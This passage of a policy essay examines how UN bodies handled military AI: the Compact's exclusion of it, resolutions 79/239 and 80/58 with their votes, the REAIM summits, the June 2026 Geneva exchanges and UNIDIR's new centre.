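Among the opponents, the United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, for the European Union, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before talks on substance had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, had mainly procedural objections. Zambia, which had helped lead the negotiations on the Compact, abstained because there was no secure funding for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue. None of the objections that EconoTimes reported was about the exclusion of military AI, so the two sides do not seem to have disagreed about it.

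### Was it a good idea to leave military AI out?

A common argument for the limit is that the UN should not do the same work twice. Digital Watch recorded that a very broad group, including the Group of 77 and China, the European Union, the United States, Russia and India, asked in the February 2024 consultations for the Compact to build on existing forums and avoid duplication. Like the rule against duplication in the Advisory Body's terms of reference, the argument explains leaving out autonomous weapons better than leaving out the rest of military AI. It had become stronger by the time states set up the Panel in 2025, because resolution 79/239 had opened a separate discussion.

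Another argument for leaving out military AI rests on law and expertise. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, exempts military systems partly because legislators considered public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. Many civilian rules make little sense in war. In the Compact, for example, states promised to give people more control over whether others use their data, but armies do not ask enemy soldiers for consent before photographing their positions. The diplomats who negotiated the Compact dealt largely with development and digital policy, and might have written bad rules for armed forces. These are reasons to write separate rules for military AI, but they do not explain why a scientific panel should be unable to study the technology in both civilian and military settings.

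The limit may also have made agreement easier. Resolutions 78/265 and 79/325 both passed without a vote, and it is hard to imagine the United States, Russia and China all accepting a version with commitments on weapons. However, the November 2026 vote shows that leaving out armed forces does not guarantee agreement. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his draft was about "technology for all", but 57 states voted against it. Only two states voted against resolution 79/239, which is entirely about military AI. That resolution mostly asked for views and a report, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it does suggest that states can agree on modest steps on military AI too.

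Critics argued for including military AI as early as the Bletchley summit. A British House of Lords committee, reporting on AI in weapon systems in December 2023, welcomed the summit but noted that it "did not cover defence". The committee wanted the government to apply its stated aim of safe and responsible AI to autonomous weapons as well. It objected that the government was being inconsistent, and would be less persuasive in asking the world to take the dangers of AI seriously if it left out the uses in which AI is most directly involved in killing people.

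*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker on the military use of commercial AI models, took the argument further. It argued that the safety debate had focused on whether models could help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and had neglected their use in intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. Commercial models learn from personal data, which could then help identify people as targets. An attacker who finds a weakness in a widely available model may also be able to exploit it in a military system built on that model. Both problems support the Advisory Body's point that civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI are hard to separate.

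In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which had signed the safety commitments in Seoul. The following month, the Assembly barred its new Scientific Panel from examining military AI. The Panel can therefore assess these companies' models, but not how the Defense Department, one of their largest government customers, uses them.

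On research, this is the stronger side of the argument. But Khlaaf and her colleagues proposed considering whether to insulate military systems from commercial models, which would make a separate military track easier to defend. As long as armies buy the same models as everyone else, the non-military limit splits the subject that the Panel is supposed to assess. The Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

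## What did resolution 79/239 start, and how does it relate to the military AI summits?

Resolution 79/239 has the opposite scope to the Compact. Its official text, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), reuses the Compact's list of eleven stages in the life of an AI system, but applies it to the military domain and specifies that the resolution "does not cover" civilian AI. A general-purpose model with no settled use could therefore fall under both texts or neither.

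### What member states agreed

Member states affirmed that international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to "matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. This wording is nearly circular, and it does not settle what the law requires of an officer who has a few seconds to approve each target. The reference to the whole life cycle is more useful because it gives a defence ministry's lawyers a reason to examine how the ministry designs and buys a targeting program, as well as the strikes that follow.

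Most of the other paragraphs encourage states to do things they were already free to do, such as assessing how military AI affects peace and security, and discussing its "responsible application" with companies, academics and civil society. States also agreed to share good practice voluntarily with developing countries. UN staff could organise discussions too, but only if voluntary contributions funded them.

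The firmest language in Box 3 of the Advisory Body's report is about human control, but resolution 79/239 mentions human control only in its preamble. The Assembly gave "human judgment and control over the use of force" there as an example of the safeguards that states need. It did not say how much control was enough, or rule out any use of AI.

The resolution's practical effect comes from its last three paragraphs. Member states asked Guterres to collect governments' views and summarise them in a report that also catalogued "existing and emerging normative proposals", meaning rules that states have adopted or suggested. They also told him to invite views from the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. They gave military AI its own place on the following year's provisional agenda, so the subject would come back even without a new proposal.

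### Why the call for views focused on areas other than autonomous weapons

The Assembly asked for views with a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", probably because it had just asked about those weapons. Under resolution 78/241 of December 2023, Guterres had collected views on them and published a report in July 2024. The Geneva group was also still working on a possible instrument, and the sponsors of resolution 79/239 wrote in the preamble that the two discussions should complement each other.

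The wording may also have been meant to reassure governments that did not want talks in New York to interfere with those in Geneva. If so, it did not win over Russia, which voted against both this resolution and the separate one on autonomous weapons. The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the goal of the autonomous weapons resolution's sponsors "unacceptable".

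The "focus" did not bar states from raising other subjects, and in their replies to Guterres they included autonomy in the use of force among the priorities for future talks.

### The vote of 2024

The Netherlands and South Korea led the resolution. When it reached the First Committee on 16 October 2024, as draft A/C.1/79/L.43, it had 22 sponsors, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore. The adopted resolution has the same text as the draft, so states that disliked parts of it had to show this by voting.

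The committee approved the draft in November by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Dutch representative said more than 60 delegations were sponsoring the text by then. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

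Russia, Iran and Israel requested votes on the draft as a whole and on individual paragraphs. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*, a record kept by a disarmament monitoring group, gives results for thirteen paragraphs. In committee, the operative paragraph on international law drew no votes against but 15 abstentions, the most of any paragraph. India abstained on this paragraph but voted for the resolution as a whole. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN (2024) explained that India does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, and that human rights law was outside the committee's remit.

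The votes against followed a different pattern. The committee voted separately on four paragraphs containing the word "responsible", and two states, presumably North Korea and Russia, opposed each of them. The only other paragraph with two votes against was the one requesting Guterres's report. "Responsible" was the organising idea of the REAIM summits, and the Dutch hosts had not invited Russia to the first one. Russia may have objected to the UN adopting the vocabulary of a process that left it out. This is an inference from the vote counts, and Russia could have opposed the same paragraphs for what they proposed.

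### What states told the Secretary-General

UNODA wrote to governments on 12 February 2025, and Guterres's report includes the replies that arrived by 11 April. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a guide, *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025), to help states write them. Even so, only 31 states replied in time, compared with 73 for the earlier report on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, or more capacity to address them. The two-month deadline probably also reduced the number of replies.

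China, Russia, India, Israel, France and the United Kingdom all replied, but the United States, one of the resolution's original sponsors, did not. Egypt was the only African state to reply, which is a poor result for a process whose main advantage over the summits is that every country can take part. Microsoft was the only company that replied.

The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), published on 5 June as document A/80/78, mostly summarises the replies without naming governments, so many of the disagreements appear as opposite claims in different parts of the report. States described speed as one of AI's main advantages but also warned that it leaves people less time to decide. Some expected more precise operations and better protection of civilians, while others feared errors in selecting targets and indiscriminate use of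 force. Both could be right. A program that ranks targets might make fewer mistakes per strike than a tired analyst and still lead to more civilian deaths if it lets an army carry out ten times as many strikes.

States also differed on how cautious to be. Some called for a precautionary approach, while one suggestion was that nobody should "stigmatize" the technology. Several governments worried about civilian AI, such as generative models, being used in conflicts. The list of risks also includes relying too heavily on outside suppliers.

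China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the country's reply separately, as *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). China urged countries, "especially those major countries", not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, which was probably aimed at the United States. It wanted "relevant weapon systems" to remain under human control, without saying which systems were relevant, and called for testing based on levels of risk. It supported a role for the UN but wanted each country to write its domestic rules according to its "national conditions". These positions would let China back a UN process without accepting any particular limit on its own forces.

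Guterres concluded that states should take concrete steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. He also urged every state with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use them.

### Resolution 80/58 and the American reversal

The Netherlands and South Korea greatly scaled back the first of these requests. Their 2025 resolution, 80/58, set up a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026 where states could discuss the report.

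Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, described the negotiations in *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Some delegations wanted confirmation that the meeting would not prejudge their future positions, and one wanted it to have no official status. Someone suggested a series of webinars. The sponsors settled on the term "exchanges", which was vague enough for most delegations. The meeting had to produce only a factual summary, which UNODA would write for the First Committee. Ong found it somewhat ironic that these "informal exchanges" were the most formal UN process on military AI so far.

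The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The resolution received eight more votes in favour than its predecessor but lost the support of the United States, the country with the most advanced military AI.

The United States had sponsored resolution 79/239 under President Biden but changed sides under President Trump. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation said the new text risked starting down the path to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. That is a far-fetched description of a resolution for a three-day meeting with no power to decide anything, but it is more reasonable as a prediction,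 because Guterres had asked for exactly such a process and many states wanted it to lead to rules. India voted in favour but again abstained on the paragraphs about international law, for the same reason as in 2024.

### How the resolutions compare with the REAIM summits

The resolution's two sponsors also organized the REAIM summits. South Korea hosted the second one in September 2024, and the two countries' draft reached the First Committee about five weeks after the summit ended.

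In The Hague in 2023, states issued a "call to action" in which they stressed responsible use of military AI in line with international law and invited governments to write national strategies and principles. Resolution 79/239 has much the same content. The "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul was more specific. For example, states that endorsed it agreed on the need to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "nuclear" does not appear in resolution 79/239. The sponsors may have dropped the subject to attract more votes. The Assembly took it up a year later in a separate resolution, which France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all opposed.

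The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, ended with recommendations, including that governments assess the risks of military AI in more detail. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the roughly 80 states present signed them.

| Text | Support | United States | China | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states endorsed it | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
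| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states endorsed it | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | 159 states voted for it | For | Did not oppose or abstain in committee | Against |
| Resolution 80/58, December 2025 | 167 states voted for it | Against | Did not oppose or abstain | Against |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 states signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

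The totals are not directly comparable, because only states at a summit could easily endorse its document, and voting for a report or a meeting commits a government to less than endorsing a list of principles. Still, support for the UN texts grew while support for the summit texts fell. China's record suggests that the forum matters as well as the content. China did not endorse the last two summit documents, but it let both resolutions pass and sent Guterres its views.

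### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The meeting under resolution 80/58 took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea gave opening remarks, according to the agenda from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2026). The United States did not attend.

Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants discussed systems already in use, including Maven, which had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many warned that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and could lead to unintended escalation. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and participants agreed on little beyond the need for more talks. South Korea's ambassador suggested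 that governments spend the next few months considering what the Assembly should do in the autumn.

Only one hour of the three days was set aside for proposed rules, according to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026), an account by three lawyers and advocates from the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International. They criticised states for treating military AI as separate from the rest of AI governance, although armies often use commercial models. They also wrote that states talked a great deal about humanitarian law and very little about human rights, even when the subject was data gathered through mass surveillance. Their final criticism was that states largely ignored the companies that build the systems, most of which did not take an active part in the discussion.

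The criticism about companies seems right to me, 

and the one about data is persuasive too, because an army may collect its training data in peacetime, when nobody disputes that human rights law applies. Their proposed remedy is harder to carry out. Joris and colleagues want military AI rules to build on existing texts such as the Compact and resolution 78/265, but states limited both of those to the non-military domain. A government that objects to the idea can simply quote the limit. India's position also shows that more attention to human rights would cost the process some of its broad support.

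### Does the UN track replace the summits?

So far the UN process and the summits run side by side. In resolution 79/239, the General Assembly encouraged efforts at every level and asked that new exchanges complement existing ones. Vestner and Cleobury, in *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, likewise described the A Coruña summit as running alongside a more formal UN process that included more states. Both work at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation that trains diplomats and officers.

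The two tracks also involve some of the same people. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador who chaired the Geneva group on autonomous weapons, promoted the draft of resolution 80/58 at a UN event for the expert commission that the first REAIM summit had set up. HCSS's *Responsible by Design*, an account by the think tank that hosts the commission, also lists Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR among the commission's experts. He had co-written the guide to help states reply to Guterres.

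Some governments want the UN to take over more of the work. Guterres's report records the view that initiatives outside the UN are useful but risk fragmentation and could undermine more inclusive talks. Egypt told the First Committee in October 2024 that it wanted more UN-led processes and wanted international norms for the military uses of AI that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover.

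After the June meeting, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) wrote in *AI in the Military Domain* that the exchanges could lead to a single, more permanent forum on military AI and related issues, open to all states. They did not expect this to be easy, because many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

Ong argued for relying less on the UN. Its disarmament bodies have traditionally restricted weapons, which deters defence ministries that want to adopt AI quickly. She thought those ministries might make more progress at defence conferences, where like-minded countries could start with practical matters such as testing. She also wanted more defence officials in the UN talks, since diplomats and lawyers cannot credibly say how an army will use a system.

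Her argument is strongest on testing, where a few willing armies could agree on a method without waiting for 193 states. It is weaker on escalation, because the countries most likely to misread each other's systems are rivals that seldom belong to the same group of like-minded states. The summits haven't solved that problem either. Neither the United States nor China signed in A Coruña, and Russia has been absent from the series since it began.

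### UNIDIR's centre and forum

In summer 2026 UNIDIR set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, with funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the centre would launch a forum on military AI on 22 October, bringing together people from "every relevant sector". The article called it the first international forum for key players on the issue, but the REAIM summits and the June exchanges came earlier. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, was vague about what the forum would do.

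The centre's work on companies is more concrete. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) offers voluntary guidelines for firms, and Geiss said the institute would consult defence technology companies, software developers and investors as it developed them. This partly fills the gap that Joris and colleagues noticed in June. Another project deals with armed groups, which Geiss said were already using AI to plan operations.

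Governments can pay for the research UNIDIR does and the discussions it hosts without accepting that the Assembly should write rules, so American funding for the centre does not mean that the United States has changed its position on resolution 80/58. The Assembly session that opened in September 2026 was responsible for deciding what should follow the Geneva exchanges.
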